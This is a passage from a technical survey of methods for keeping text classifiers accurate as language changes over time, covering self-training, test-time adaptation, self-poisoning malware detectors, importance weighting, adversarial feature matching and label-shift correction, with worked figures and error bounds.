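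Most of the model's difficulty does seem to be in choosing the type. When the researchers ignored types and checked only whether the entities had been found, the old model's F1 score rose from 64.8 to 78.4. Self-labelling changed that score by at most 0.3 points.

### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Agarwal and Nenkova's tweets | TweetNER7 |
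|---|---|---|
| Years | 2014–2019 | 2019–2021 |
| Entity types | 3 | 7 |
| Old gold tweets for training | 1,600 | 4,616 |
| Self-labelled new tweets | 2,000 | about 88,000 |
| Period covered by RoBERTa's pre-training | almost entirely | no |
| Basis of the result | average over several years and three runs | one pair of years, one run |

The number of pseudo-labels is probably not the reason. They outnumbered the gold labels by 19 to 1 on TweetNER7, but Ushio and colleagues report the same result with fewer pseudo-labels.

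They suggest instead that the change over time in TweetNER7 is harder to overcome. The gains from recent gold labels do not clearly support this, since RoBERTa gained 1.5 points on TweetNER7 and 1.4 in Agarwal and Nenkova's experiment. The two datasets could still change in different ways. With seven entity types, a model has more ways to misclassify a name consistently. Merging TweetNER7's types into three broader ones would test this, but the paper reports no such experiment.

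Another possibility is that Agarwal and Nenkova's student models benefited from having more examples, whatever their date. Their gold set was only about a third the size of TweetNER7's, so extra tweets may have made training more stable. On TweetNER7, extra tweets from either year had no effect. Self-labelling old tweets in the earlier data set would show whether the date mattered.

RoBERTa's pre-training may also have contributed. Its pre-training text covered most of the years in the earlier data set, so the model may have already learned about many of the new names, and self-labelling may only have helped it use that information. The text could not have included names that first appeared in 2020. Repeating self-labelling on TweetNER7 with a model pre-trained on tweets up to 2021 would test this explanation. Ushio and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on the old labels, and it scored 64.2,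 no better than RoBERTa, but they tried self-labelling only with RoBERTa.

### Tests on documents and reviews

More recent experiments on other tasks favour the sceptical view. Liu and colleagues included self-labelling among the methods they compared with their own in 2026. Using Agarwal and Nenkova's procedure, they measured these changes in micro F1, averaged over three runs:

- **Clinical notes:** from 52.9 to 52.3, or −2% of the gap to gold retraining
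- **EU legal documents:** from 64.5 to 62.4, or −10% of the gap
- **Computer science abstracts:** from 45.9 to 46.0, or less than 1% of the gap

New gold labels would have added 22 to 26 points on these tasks, so a lack of room for improvement cannot explain the poor results.

Documents in these collections can belong to several categories. For at least a quarter of the new documents, the old model gave no category a probability of 50% or more, so with the usual cut-off it would assign them none. A student trained on such pseudo-labels learns to leave categories out. The results for legal documents fit this explanation. Recall fell from 56.9% to 54.2%, while precision rose from 79.7% to 80.8%. Macro F1 fell by 4.7 points, more than micro F1.

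The same three researchers had already obtained mixed results on customer reviews. Liu, Han and Huang (2025), in *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts*, predicted star ratings in four languages. They trained on older reviews and tested on the most recent fifth. Self-labelling changed macro F1 as follows:

| Language | Source-only | Self-labelling | Change |
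|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.9 | 40.5 | −8.4 |
| French | 35.1 | 38.1 | +3.0 |
| German | 34.0 | 28.3 | −5.7 |
| Danish | 49.8 | 46.5 | −3.3 |

The researchers suspect that pseudo-labels amplify the old model's errors on rare ratings. In these reviews, the most common rating was between 26 and 43 times as frequent as the rarest. They add that this could explain why the damage was greatest where the old model was already weak, as in French and German. The self-labelling results do not fit that pattern, because French improved and English, where the old model was among the strongest, lost the most. The imbalance may still be the cause, but it does not predict which languages will do worse.

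### When only the old model remains

Privacy rules or a contract may require a company to delete its old data but let it keep the model. The company then can't compute the first half of the loss, so the student can learn the task only from the teacher's labels.

Leaving out the old gold labels need not reduce accuracy much. On TweetNER7, the student trained only on self-labelled new tweets scored 64.2, and the student that also had the old gold labels scored 64.3. Both roughly reproduced the teacher, so a developer can use this method to transfer an old classifier to a different model without the original data. The method did not make the classifier more up to date.

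In one case, leaving out the old gold labels gave a better result. For a LongEval entry on tweet sentiment, Ninalga trained a student on pseudo-labels and then on the old gold labels. On the later of two test sets, the teacher's macro F1 was 0.660. The student's was 0.692 after training on pseudo-labels alone, but fell to 0.673 after the gold labels. Training on the old labels may have made the student fit the earlier period more closely.

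But the order reversed when Ninalga replaced the year that the models read in front of each tweet with a random year during self-labelling. The student scored 0.665 before the gold labels and 0.672 after them. Ninalga also trained each model until its score on an evaluation set stopped improving, which may have inflated the results. Ushio and Camacho-Collados found no benefit from new labels on data from the same task, so it is unclear whether the gain had anything to do with the passage of time.

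A developer can also update the old model directly on new texts, without training a student. Liu and colleagues tested two methods that adjust the weights to make the model's predictions more certain, which has much the same effect as training on hard labels. SAR raised micro F1 on computer science abstracts by 4.8 points, about 18% of the gap, but lowered it slightly on clinical notes and legal documents. EATA uses only predictions that are fairly certain and limits how far the weights can move, but it still lost 6.9 points on clinical notes and 8.0 on abstracts.

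Amazon wanted to rely less on human labels for speech recognition. In *Adjunct-Emeritus Distillation for Semi-Supervised Language Model Adaptation*, Novotney, Gu and Bulyko (2021), working at Amazon, considered what to do when a voice assistant's old human transcripts are gone and all that remains is a model trained on them to predict which words people will say. Training a new model on automatic transcripts alone brings only modest gains, because it also learns the speech recogniser's mistakes.

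They therefore trained a student from two imperfect teachers at once. The "emeritus" in the method's name seems to refer to the old model, which learned from accurate but dated transcripts, while the "adjunct" supplies more recent knowledge. In a simulation with a year's gap in human transcription, the student's perplexity was 14% lower than the old model's. The student also did better than one trained by ordinary distillation, the standard way of training one model to imitate another. The 14% doesn't show how close the student came to a model trained on fresh human transcripts, and because perplexity measures word prediction, it doesn't show how well the method would work for classification.

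## Self-training repeated from one period to the next

In a single round of self-labelling, one old model labels text from every later period, including text that has little in common with its training data. In gradual self-training, the model labels text from the next period, trains on those labels, and then repeats the process for the following period. Each model therefore labels only text slightly newer than its own training data, but it also trains on its predecessor's labelling errors.

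### Small steps in place of one jump

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, describe the basic procedure. The developer sorts the unlabelled data by date into periods 1 to T and then proceeds as follows:

1. The developer trains a first model, θ₀, on gold labels from the source period.
2. θ₀ labels the examples from period 1.
3. A new model, θ₁, trains on those pseudo-labels alone.
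4. θ₁ labels period 2, θ₂ trains on the result, and the process continues up to period T.

The model after period t is θₜ = ST(θₜ₋₁, Sₜ), where Sₜ is the unlabelled data from period t and ST is one round of self-labelling. More recent variants, such as *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) and *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), still label data with the current model and retrain it on those labels.

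Suppose a classifier is trained on complaints about vaccine mandates. In summer, people begin to complain about mandates and vaccine passes together, in autumn about passes and boosters, and in winter about boosters alone. The winter tweets contain nothing the first classifier learned to recognize. But it can label the summer tweets, a second model trained on those can label the autumn tweets, and a third trained on the autumn tweets can label the winter ones. This method requires tweets from both summer and autumn.

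Kumar and colleagues tested the method on images and artificial data, not with language models. They trained a small neural network to predict the gender of high school seniors from yearbook photographs. After training on labelled photos from 1905–1935, it was 98% accurate on other photos from those years but only 75% accurate on photos from 1969–1973. Self-training directly on the newest photos raised this to 77%, and self-training on all the later photos pooled raised it to 79%. Gradual self-training, which went through the photos in order of date, raised it to 84%. The benefit was much larger on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees. Accuracy on the most rotated digits was 32% without adaptation, 38% with pooled self-training and 88% with gradual self-training.

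The intermediate data has to connect the old examples to the new ones. In another test, Kumar and colleagues replaced the partly rotated digits with mixtures of upright and fully rotated ones, adding 5 percentage points more rotated digits at each step. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as with direct adaptation. The mixture changed gradually, but no digit in it was partly rotated. Text may change over time in either way. If a new kind of complaint becomes more common but shares no wording with earlier complaints, sorting the tweets by month will not help.

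To keep each model from simply copying its predecessor, Kumar and colleagues used hard labels and regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. In a separate run on the yearbook photos, accuracy was 82.6% with the full method, 80.1% with soft labels and 76.5% without regularisation. On the digits, more data did not make up for missing regularisation, although it often does in ordinary training.

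### How errors compound

Suppose the first model has an error rate of 5%, and each step multiplies the error by 1.2. After five steps the rate is about 12%. If the first model, used unchanged, would have an error rate of 30% on the same text, self-training is well worth using. After ten steps, the self-trained model's error rate reaches 31% and the advantage is gone.

Kumar and colleagues proved a limit on this growth for linear classifiers with two classes. They made four assumptions:

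- In every period, some linear classifier separates the classes well and leaves a margin, a gap between its boundary and the examples.
- From one period to the next, the examples within each class move by less than this margin.
- The proportions of the classes do not change.
- The numbers that represent the examples are not too large on average.

The boundary itself may move, so the right label for a given example can change over time. The third assumption rules out label shift, and with it data such as the vaccine tweets. Under these assumptions, with high probability,

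new loss ≤ 2 / (1 − ρR) · old loss + α* + sampling error

The loss runs from 0 to 1 and counts both wrong answers and right answers too close to the boundary. The margin is 1/R and ρ is the distance the examples move, so ρR is the fraction of the margin that the change uses up. α* is the loss of the best possible classifier for the new period, and the sampling error shrinks as the amount of unlabelled data grows. Over T steps, with β = 2 / (1 − ρR), the limit becomes

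final loss ≤ β^(T+1) · (initial loss + sampling error)

The factor β is never below 2, so this guarantee is far more pessimistic than the invented factor of 1.2. If a loss of 5% doubles at each step, it passes 100% by the fifth, and the guarantee no longer limits the loss. A better proof cannot remove the exponential growth under these assumptions, because Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss roughly doubles every two steps until it reaches one half, even with unlimited unlabelled data. But in another of their examples, a classifier that starts out perfect gets every answer wrong after two steps if no one adapts it, and self-training directly on the last period does not help.

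The formula gives the lowest limit on the loss when steps are of moderate size. Suppose the examples move by 90% of the margin in total. Ignoring the smaller terms, one step multiplies the loss by up to 20. Two equal steps multiply it by up to 3.6 each, or about 13 in total, and three multiply it by up to about 23 in total. If the total movement exceeds the margin, a single step has no guarantee. A developer should therefore take as few steps as possible while keeping each well within the margin. Extra rounds can do harm even when the data has stopped changing, because the proof still allows the loss to grow by its initial value at each step.

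Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a less pessimistic limit under weaker assumptions, in which errors add up instead of multiplying:

final error ≤ initial error + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

Here Δ is the average distance between neighbouring periods, n is the number of unlabelled examples in each, and O and Õ hide constants and slowly growing factors. Each new model closely imitates the previous one, so its error can exceed the previous model's only by an amount that depends on how far the data has moved and how small the sample is. Δ covers examples and labels together, so concept shift and label shift increase it but do not invalidate the result. In the invented example, adding one percentage point per step would give an error of 10% after five steps and 15% after ten.

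The term TΔ is the length of the whole route from the old data to the new. Dividing that route into more steps leaves its length unchanged but adds sampling error with each step. If a developer has 12,000 unlabelled texts from one year, T/√n is 0.38 with twelve monthly steps of 1,000 texts and 0.07 with four quarterly steps of 3,000. The last term instead falls as the models train on more data in total. Wang and colleagues accordingly found that error first fell and then rose as they added steps, in tests of small networks on images and on tables of forest measurements.

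An archive may also lack data for some periods. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, filled such gaps with artificial examples made by interpolating between a model's internal representations of neighbouring periods. In tests, again on images and forest data, this helped when few real intermediate periods were available.

### Repeated self-training on dated text

Chuang and colleagues tested repeated self-training on four collections of text. The first was their vaccine tweets, which had ten target periods. The second was tweets about company mergers (2015–2018), which had fourteen target periods and were labelled by whether the tweet supports, refutes or comments on a merger or is unrelated to it. The other two came from Luu and colleagues' scientific-term and news-publisher tasks and had three target periods each.

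They kept the training examples in a buffer, which at first held only the gold labels. For each period, they fine-tuned a new model on the buffer, labelled that period's text with it, and added the results. The fixed buffer always held as many examples as the source period, so new pseudo-labels pushed out the oldest examples. The growing buffer kept everything. For comparison, they also tested:

- **One-pass labelling**, in which the source-only model labels all later periods at once and a new model trains on everything
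- **Adversarial training**, which makes old and new texts hard to tell apart in the model's internal representation
- **Continued pre-training** on each period's text

These are the average macro F1 scores for BERT-large, with the gap closed in brackets. Gold retraining uses old and new labels together.

| Method | Vaccine tweets | Merger tweets | Scientific terms | News publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
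| Source-only | 0.509 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.406 |
| Adversarial training | 0.519 (6%) | 0.647 (17%) | 0.511 (8%) | 0.440 (14%) |
| Continued pre-training | 0.524 (8%) | 0.664 (28%) | 0.503 (5%) | 0.458 (21%) |
| One-pass labelling | 0.460 (−28%) | 0.633 (9%) | 0.593 (32%) | 0.363 (−18%) |
| Fixed buffer | 0.569 (34%) | 0.697 (47%) | 0.520 (10%) | 0.469 (26%) |
| Growing buffer | 0.611 (57%) | 0.739 (72%) | 0.684 (59%) | 0.492 (35%) |
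| Gold retraining | 0.687 | 0.785 | 0.822 | 0.651 |

The growing buffer was the best method on all four tasks and closed 35% to 72% of the gap. One-pass labelling fell below the source-only model on two tasks. Continued pre-training was at a disadvantage on the vaccine tweets, where it had at most 500 new tweets per period. Agarwal and Nenkova had already found that continued pre-training can be unstable with so little text.

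The growing buffer probably did better than the fixed one partly because it kept the gold labels. On the publisher task, every period had 1,600 articles, so the first set of pseudo-labels replaced all the gold labels in the fixed buffer. On the vaccine tweets, the fixed buffer had lost its gold labels after about four months. The experiment does not separate the effect of keeping gold labels from that of keeping more examples. The growing buffer also takes more computation because each new model trains on a larger set, and the total grows with the square of the number of periods.

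Chuang and colleagues also measured how different the periods were. Neighbouring periods were almost always more alike than the source period and any later one, as gradual self-training requires. The method gained more in periods further from the source.

One change was sudden, however. Until mid-2017 nearly all the merger tweets concerned health companies, but in July and August 2017, 92% were about Disney and 21st Century Fox. The scores of the source-only model and both buffer methods dropped sharply, and only those of the buffer methods recovered quickly in the following periods. In the published algorithm, the model for each period trains only on earlier periods, so the first model tested on the new merger had little or no training data about it. The next model trained on pseudo-labelled tweets about the merger. Many of those labels must have been usable, perhaps because people express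 doubt about a merger in similar ways whichever companies are involved.

### Why class balancing decided the result

Before training each model, Chuang and colleagues repeated examples from the rarer classes until all classes were equally common. When they left this step out, nearly all the gains disappeared except on the merger tweets. The table gives the gap closed:

| Task | Fixed buffer, balanced | Fixed buffer, unbalanced | Growing buffer, balanced | Growing buffer, unbalanced |
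|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine tweets | 34% | −1% | 57% | 1% |
| Merger tweets | 47% | 51% | 72% | 74% |
| Scientific terms | 10% | −61% | 59% | −7% |
| News publisher | 26% | −14% | 35% | −12% |

A small bias against a rare class can grow with every round. Suppose 40% of one month's tweets oppose vaccination, but the model finds only six in ten of them and raises no false alarms, so its pseudo-labels put the share at 24%. A model trained on those labels learns that opposition is rarer than it is. It finds fewer opposing tweets the next month, and its pseudo-labels put the share lower still. Balancing interrupts this because every new model is trained on equal numbers of both classes.

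The class proportions in the source periods fit this explanation. Only 14% of the early vaccine tweets opposed vaccination, so balancing repeated each opposing tweet about six times. Only 37 of the 1,976 early scientific terms were metrics, but that class counts as much in macro F1 as each of the other five. The merger tweets were less unevenly distributed, with 12% in the rarest class, and did not need balancing.

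Equal proportions are only a guess about the new period. They suited the vaccine tweets because opposition became much more common. If opposition had fallen to 5%, balancing might have wrongly labeled many tweets as opposed. Methods that correct for label shift try to estimate the new proportions instead.

Balancing also makes it harder to tell how much the repeated steps helped. Each task has only one source-only model, rather than one trained with balancing and one without, so some of the improvement may come from balancing the old gold labels. One-pass labelling may not have used balancing, since the paper describes it only for the two buffers. Without balancing, the growing buffer still beat one-pass labelling on three tasks, scoring 0.511 on the vaccine tweets, 0.742 on the merger tweets and 0.377 on the publisher task. On scientific terms it scored 0.461, far below one-pass labelling's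 0.593. Small steps therefore seem to help on some tasks even without balancing, but not on all.

This may also help explain why single rounds of self-labelling often failed in other experiments. Liu and colleagues blamed rare classes for their losses on customer reviews. A developer who tries self-training should probably deal with class proportions before adding more rounds.

### A larger model with a smaller gap

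Chuang and colleagues repeated two of the tests with FLAN-T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters. To save computation, they trained only a small set of added weights.

| Method | Vaccine tweets | Scientific terms |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 0.795 | 0.809 |
| Continued pre-training | 0.731 | 0.503 |
| One-pass labelling | 0.816 (46%) | 0.820 (33%) |
| Fixed buffer | 0.812 (37%) | 0.822 (39%) |
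| Growing buffer | 0.821 (57%) | 0.842 (100%) |
| Gold retraining | 0.841 | 0.842 |

On scientific terms, the growing buffer closed the whole gap, but the gap was only 3.3 points, compared with 33.7 for BERT. On the vaccine tweets, it closed 57% of the gap, the same share as with BERT, but the gain was 2.6 points instead of 10.2. With about 1,400 vaccine tweets in the test sets, chance could move a score by about a point, so the differences between the three self-training methods on that task are too small to rank them.

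With the larger model, unlike with BERT, one-pass labelling improved both results. A teacher that already labels most of the new text correctly may need fewer intermediate steps. On the vaccine tweets, the larger model's source-only score was 11 points higher than BERT's score after gold retraining, so switching models raised the score more than any method of adapting BERT.

Continued pre-training lowered the score on scientific terms by 31 points, and the paper does not establish why. Given this drop, the larger model's good performance under self-training is not evidence that such models tolerate every kind of update.

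### Updating the model while it runs

In test-time adaptation, the online version of this idea, the model updates itself on each small batch of new data as it arrives, usually without access to the old labelled examples. *Test Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Dong, Jia and Dang, 2026) describes two common approaches.

Entropy minimisation makes the model more certain of its predictions. If the model gives class c the probability p_c, the entropy is

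H(p) = −Σ p_c · log p_c, summed over the classes

With two classes, the entropy is 0.61 for a 70% prediction, 0.33 for a 90% prediction and 0 for complete certainty. To lower the entropy after each batch, the method changes some of the weights, often only those in the layers that rescale values inside the network.

The other approach uses a slowly updated teacher. Two copies of the model start out identical. The teacher supplies pseudo-labels, the student trains on them, and the teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's:

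θ_teacher ← γ · θ_teacher + (1 − γ) · θ_student

With γ = 0.99, the teacher's weights move 1% of the way toward the student's after each batch, so a single bad batch has little effect on the pseudo-labels. But the original weights make up only 37% of the average after 100 updates, and less than 1% after 500. If the student keeps making the same mistake, it will eventually appear in the teacher's pseudo-labels too.

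Both approaches can collapse, so that the model assigns every text to the same class. Minimizing entropy does not prevent this, because a model that does so with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible. In small batches, a few unusual examples can push the weights in the wrong direction. Errors can also build up over many batches until the model has lost what it learned from the gold labels.

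Dong and colleagues tested eleven methods on recognising emotions in speech, with a speech model rather than a language model. A classifier trained on one collection of recordings and tested on another had an accuracy of 37.8% and an F1 score of 26.7. One form of entropy minimisation lowered these to 30.5% and 14.9, and one slowly updated teacher to 32.7% and 19.0. With four equally common emotions, a classifier that always chose the same one would get 25% and 10, so the steep fall in F1 suggests that the predictions had become concentrated on fewer emotions. Most other methods of both kinds made little difference or did harm. Dong and colleagues suggest that emotions are often too ambiguous for methods that demand a single confident answer. The same could be true of tweets whose stance is unclear.

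A method that does not change the network's weights did better in this test. It calculates a typical representation of each class from the model's most confident predictions and assigns each new example to the closest class. This raised accuracy from 37.8% to 43.8% but made almost no difference on the other tasks.

*SLM-TTA* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoided accumulated damage by restoring the original weights after every batch of five examples. The language model had 5.6 billion parameters and accepted speech as well as text. On recordings with background noise, entropy minimisation cut the word error rate from 5.8% to 5.0% with the best of several settings. With echoes added, the rate fell by 6.4 points from 32.7%. These tests varied the sound quality, not the period the language came from. The method also cannot follow a trend, because the model starts each batch from the same original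 weights.

For dated text, the main evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who got mixed results with SAR and EATA, both forms of entropy minimisation. A developer who uses test-time adaptation should at least keep a copy of the original weights and watch for sudden changes in the predicted class proportions.

### Filters that retrain against an adversary

The clearest warning about systems that learn from their own decisions comes from malware detectors, which are not language models. They classify programs by features such as the permissions an app requests, and malware developers keep changing their programs to avoid detection.

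*DroidEvolver* (2019) presented an Android malware detector that updates itself without true labels. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) recount in *ADAPT* that its performance suddenly collapsed when other researchers tested it with realistic proportions of harmless and malicious apps. The detector had trained on its own wrong labels, made more errors of the same kind, and trained on those too, a process security researchers call self-poisoning.

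Alam and colleagues compared DroidEvolver++, an improved version of DroidEvolver, with their own self-training method, ADAPT. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The unadapted detector, ADAPT and gold retraining all use XGBoost, which is based on decision trees, while DroidEvolver++ uses simpler linear classifiers.

| Test data | Unadapted | DroidEvolver++ | ADAPT | Gold retraining |
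|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–2021 | 44.9 | 34.7 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android apps, 2013–2018 | 66.5 | 42.3 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| Windows programs, 2020 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Windows programs, 2018 | 92.3 | 76.9 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files, 2012 | 97.9 | 60.8 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

DroidEvolver++ did worse than the unadapted detector on all five collections, though its simpler classifiers may account for part of the difference. A self-training version of another tree-based method flagged 92% of the harmless Windows programs from 2018 as malware and missed 80% of the malware among the PDF files. A similar detector without adaptation had flagged 3.5% of the harmless Windows programs and missed 3.3% of the PDF malware.

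ADAPT closed 52% and 35% of the gap on the two Android collections. It keeps the original gold labels and, because malware changes faster than harmless software, sets a separate confidence threshold for each class. In the best settings, the threshold was at least 96% for harmless apps but only about 63–70% for malware. A high threshold for both classes would have excluded much of the new malware from training. However, the lower malware threshold led ADAPT to mislabel a growing number of harmless apps, especially after more than four years without new gold labels. On the longer Android collection, the detector flagged 2.3% of harmless apps with ADAPT, compared with 1.0% without adaptation.

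A detector's high confidence does not protect it against an opponent who looks for confident mistakes. *MORPH* (2024), which also studies self-training for malware detection, notes that even a very confident prediction can be wrong and leave malware undetected. If the detector then trains on that prediction, it becomes even more likely to miss similar malware.

Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, report better results on Windows malware from March to December 2024. Their method discards pseudo-labels that are uncertain or belong to unusual examples. It raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points and came within 4 points of training on true labels. But their monthly update example assumes that analysts have labelled all the earlier months, so mistakes do not pass from one update to the next. The method also worked poorly for classes with few examples and was most effective with at least 244 per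 class, while a new attack would start with far fewer.

An attacker could exploit the gradual steps that make self-training work. A spammer might send messages that differ only slightly from ordinary mail, so that a filter labels them harmless with high confidence. After the filter has retrained on those labels, the spammer could send messages slightly more like an obvious advertisement and repeat the process. Each change would be small enough for the filter to keep accepting the messages, but every pseudo-label it gave them would be wrong. Alam and colleagues did not test such deliberate attacks and describe defending against them as an open problem.

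## Matching old and new data, and what unlabelled text cannot reveal

Self-training adds new text to the training set with labels that may be wrong. Developers can instead use new text only to measure how it differs from old text and correct for the difference. Training then needs only the gold labels from the source period. But each correction relies on an assumption about what has stayed the same, and developers cannot confirm that assumption from unlabelled text.

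### Weighting old examples

Importance weighting suits covariate shift, under which the old labels are still right and only the mix of texts is out of date. To correct the mix, the developer gives each old example the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

and minimises the weighted loss (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · loss(xᵢ, yᵢ). A kind of text that has become five times as common counts five times as much.

Suppose 90% of the old tweets are about masks and 10% are about vaccine passes, while in the new period each topic makes up half. Mask tweets get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and vaccine-pass tweets get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The same weights can be used to predict accuracy. If a classifier gets 5% of mask tweets and 30% of pass tweets wrong, its error rate is 7.5% on the old mix and 17.5% on the new one.

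Nobody can count how often every possible tweet occurs, so developers usually estimate the weights with a second classifier, which learns to tell old text from new. If it trains on equal numbers of both and gives a text the probability c(x) of being new, then

w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

A text with an 80% chance of being new gets a weight of 4.

Uneven weights make the training set less informative. In a sample of 1,000 old tweets from the example, 100 pass tweets carry half the total weight. A common measure of effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is 360, so random variation matters about as much as it would with 360 equally weighted tweets. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) argue in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that weighting needs unrealistically large samples to control this variation. Weighting also cannot help with a topic missing from the old collection, because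 there are no examples to weight.

Weighting can even turn a perfect classifier into a useless one. In an example from the same paper, with numbers chosen here, each text is a single number, and old texts are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The right label is positive up to 0.7, negative from 0.7 to 0.9, and positive again above 0.9. The model can choose only one cut-off, and it predicts positive below it and negative above it. All the new texts lie above 0.9.

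Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which is the best choice for the old texts. If the labels above 0.9 are still positive, that cut-off gets every new text wrong, while weighting, which counts only the old texts above 0.9, moves the cut-off to 1 and gets every new text right. If the labels above 0.9 have since become negative, ordinary training gets every new text right and weighting gets every one wrong. The developer has the same old labels and the same new texts in both cases, so cannot tell which method to use.

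### Features that do not depend on the period

Domain-adversarial training changes the model's features, the numbers that represent a text inside the network. It aims for features from which no classifier can tell whether a text is old or new. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, describe it as a game between two networks with opposite goals. The full system has three parts:

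- **An encoder, g,** turns each text into features.
- **A label classifier, f,** predicts the label from the features.
- **A discriminator, d,** predicts from the same features whether the text is old or new.

The objective is

min over g and f, max over d: L_label(f, g) − μ · L_period(d, g)

L_label is the average loss on the old gold labels, L_period is the discriminator's average loss on texts from both periods, and μ sets the balance between them. Each round of training makes three changes:

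1. The encoder and the label classifier take a step that lowers the label loss.
2. The discriminator takes a step that lowers its own loss.
3. The encoder takes a step that raises the discriminator's loss, which removes information about the period from the features.

A common implementation makes all three changes at once by reversing the sign of the discriminator's gradient before it reaches the encoder. When training succeeds, the discriminator performs no better than chance.

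On the vaccine tweets, the features might still show that a tweet complains about a restriction but no longer show whether the restriction is a mandate or a pass. A label classifier trained on complaints about mandates would then also work on complaints about passes. The label loss is essential because without it, the encoder could hide the period perfectly by giving every text the same features, which would be useless for predicting labels.

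Some methods match simpler statistics without a discriminator. CORAL penalises differences in the features' averages and in how they vary together. Subspace alignment finds the main directions in which old and new features vary, then maps the old directions onto the new ones. An older approach uses pivots, which are features common to both collections, to connect unfamiliar features. Ramponi and Plank found in 2020 that researchers had applied neural versions of this approach only to sentiment classification.

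### Correcting for changed class proportions

Under label shift, only the class proportions change, so a classifier's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same and reveal the new proportions.

Take a classifier that correctly flags 80% of the tweets against vaccination and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The developer measures both rates on old labelled tweets that were not part of the training set. In the new period, the classifier flags 38% of tweets. If π is the true share of tweets against vaccination, then

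0.38 = 0.8 · π + 0.1 · (1 − π)

so π = (0.38 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.40. The true share is 40%, although the classifier flagged 38% and many of those flags were wrong.

With more classes, the two rates become a confusion matrix C, in which the entry C(i, j) is the share of class j that the classifier assigns to class i. If q lists the shares of new texts that it assigns to each class, then q = C · π, and the developer solves for the true shares:

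π = C⁻¹ · q

For a health agency that only wants to track public opinion, these shares may be enough. To improve individual predictions, the developer can retrain with each old example weighted by its class's new share divided by its old one. It is also possible to adjust the classifier's probabilities directly. If the share against vaccination was 20% in the old period and is now 40%, the odds that a tweet is against should rise by a factor of

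(0.40 / 0.20) / (0.60 / 0.80) = 2.67

A tweet that the old classifier gave a 30% chance now has a 53% chance, so its predicted label changes. This calculation requires that the classifier's probabilities were accurate in the old period.

The estimate is less reliable when the classifier is weak. With the rates above, a one-percentage-point error in the flagged share changes the estimate by 1.4 points. With a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the same error changes it by 10 points.

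The method fails if the texts within a class have also changed. Suppose opponents of vaccination adopt new arguments, and the hit rate falls from 80% to 50% without anyone noticing. If the true share is still 40%, the classifier flags 26% of tweets (0.5 · 0.4 + 0.1 · 0.6). The correction still uses the old hit rate, so it estimates the share at 23%. A developer would conclude that opposition is much weaker than it is.

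A flagged share of 38% could likewise come from a true share of 40% and a hit rate of 80%, or a true share of 70% and a hit rate of 50%. If the classifier flagged only 5% of tweets, fewer than the 10% expected from false alarms alone, the estimated share would be negative and so obviously wrong. But any flagged share between 10% and 80% gives a plausible estimate, even if it is wrong.

### What limits the error in the new period

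Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier with two classes can do on new data. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

new error ≤ old error + ½ · d + λ

The distance d depends on the type of classifier. Two classifiers of that type may disagree on different shares of the old and new texts, and ½ · d is the largest difference between those shares for any such pair. For example, if two classifiers disagree on 5% of old tweets and 25% of new ones, ½ · d is at least 20 percentage points. Measuring d requires no human labels. In practice, developers approximate it by training a classifier to separate old texts from new ones. The easier they are to separate, the larger the distance.

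The last term, λ, is the lowest total error rate that any single classifier of that type can achieve when its error rates on the old and new periods are added together. It is small if one set of rules works for both periods.

The proof compares the classifier with this best joint classifier. On old text, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement on new text can exceed the rate on old text by at most ½ · d. Wherever the classifier is wrong on new text, either it disagrees with the joint classifier or both are wrong. Combining these facts gives the formula.

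If the old error is 5%, ½ · d is 10% and λ is 4%, the new error is at most 19%. If λ is 40%, the limit is 55%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from random guessing between two classes. The actual error could be much lower in either case, but the developer would have no guarantee of that.

Old labels are enough to estimate the old error, and unlabelled text from both periods is enough to estimate the distance d. But estimating λ requires new labels, because it includes an error rate on the new period. λ can be large even when d is zero, for example when two collections of posts are identical but the rules for labelling them have changed.

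The problem remains even under covariate shift, the assumption that a text's label does not change between periods. In an example from the paper on impossibility theorems, old and new texts alternate along a line, with every old text negative and every new one positive. The two collections cover the line in almost the same way, so the distance between them is tiny. The assumption holds because no text appears in both periods, but it does not help to label the new texts. Few long texts in real collections recur word for word either, so a developer also has to assume that similar texts have similar labels.

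### How matching can raise the error

Adversarial training reduces the error on the old data and the distance between the features of the old and new data. Zhao and colleagues showed that it can also increase λ, without any sign of this in the training losses.

The problem is clearest when class proportions change. In the vaccine tweets of Chuang and colleagues, the share against vaccination rose from 14% to 57%. If matching makes the two periods' features identically distributed, any classifier that uses those features must flag the same share of tweets as anti-vaccine in both periods. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the old tweets flags 14% of them, so it also flags 14% of the new ones and misses anti-vaccine tweets that make up at least 43% of all new tweets. Flagging more tweets could reduce the errors on new tweets but would add errors on old ones, and the two error rates would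 still add up to at least 43%.

Zhao and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind:

old error + new error ≥ ½ · (distance between class proportions − distance between features)²

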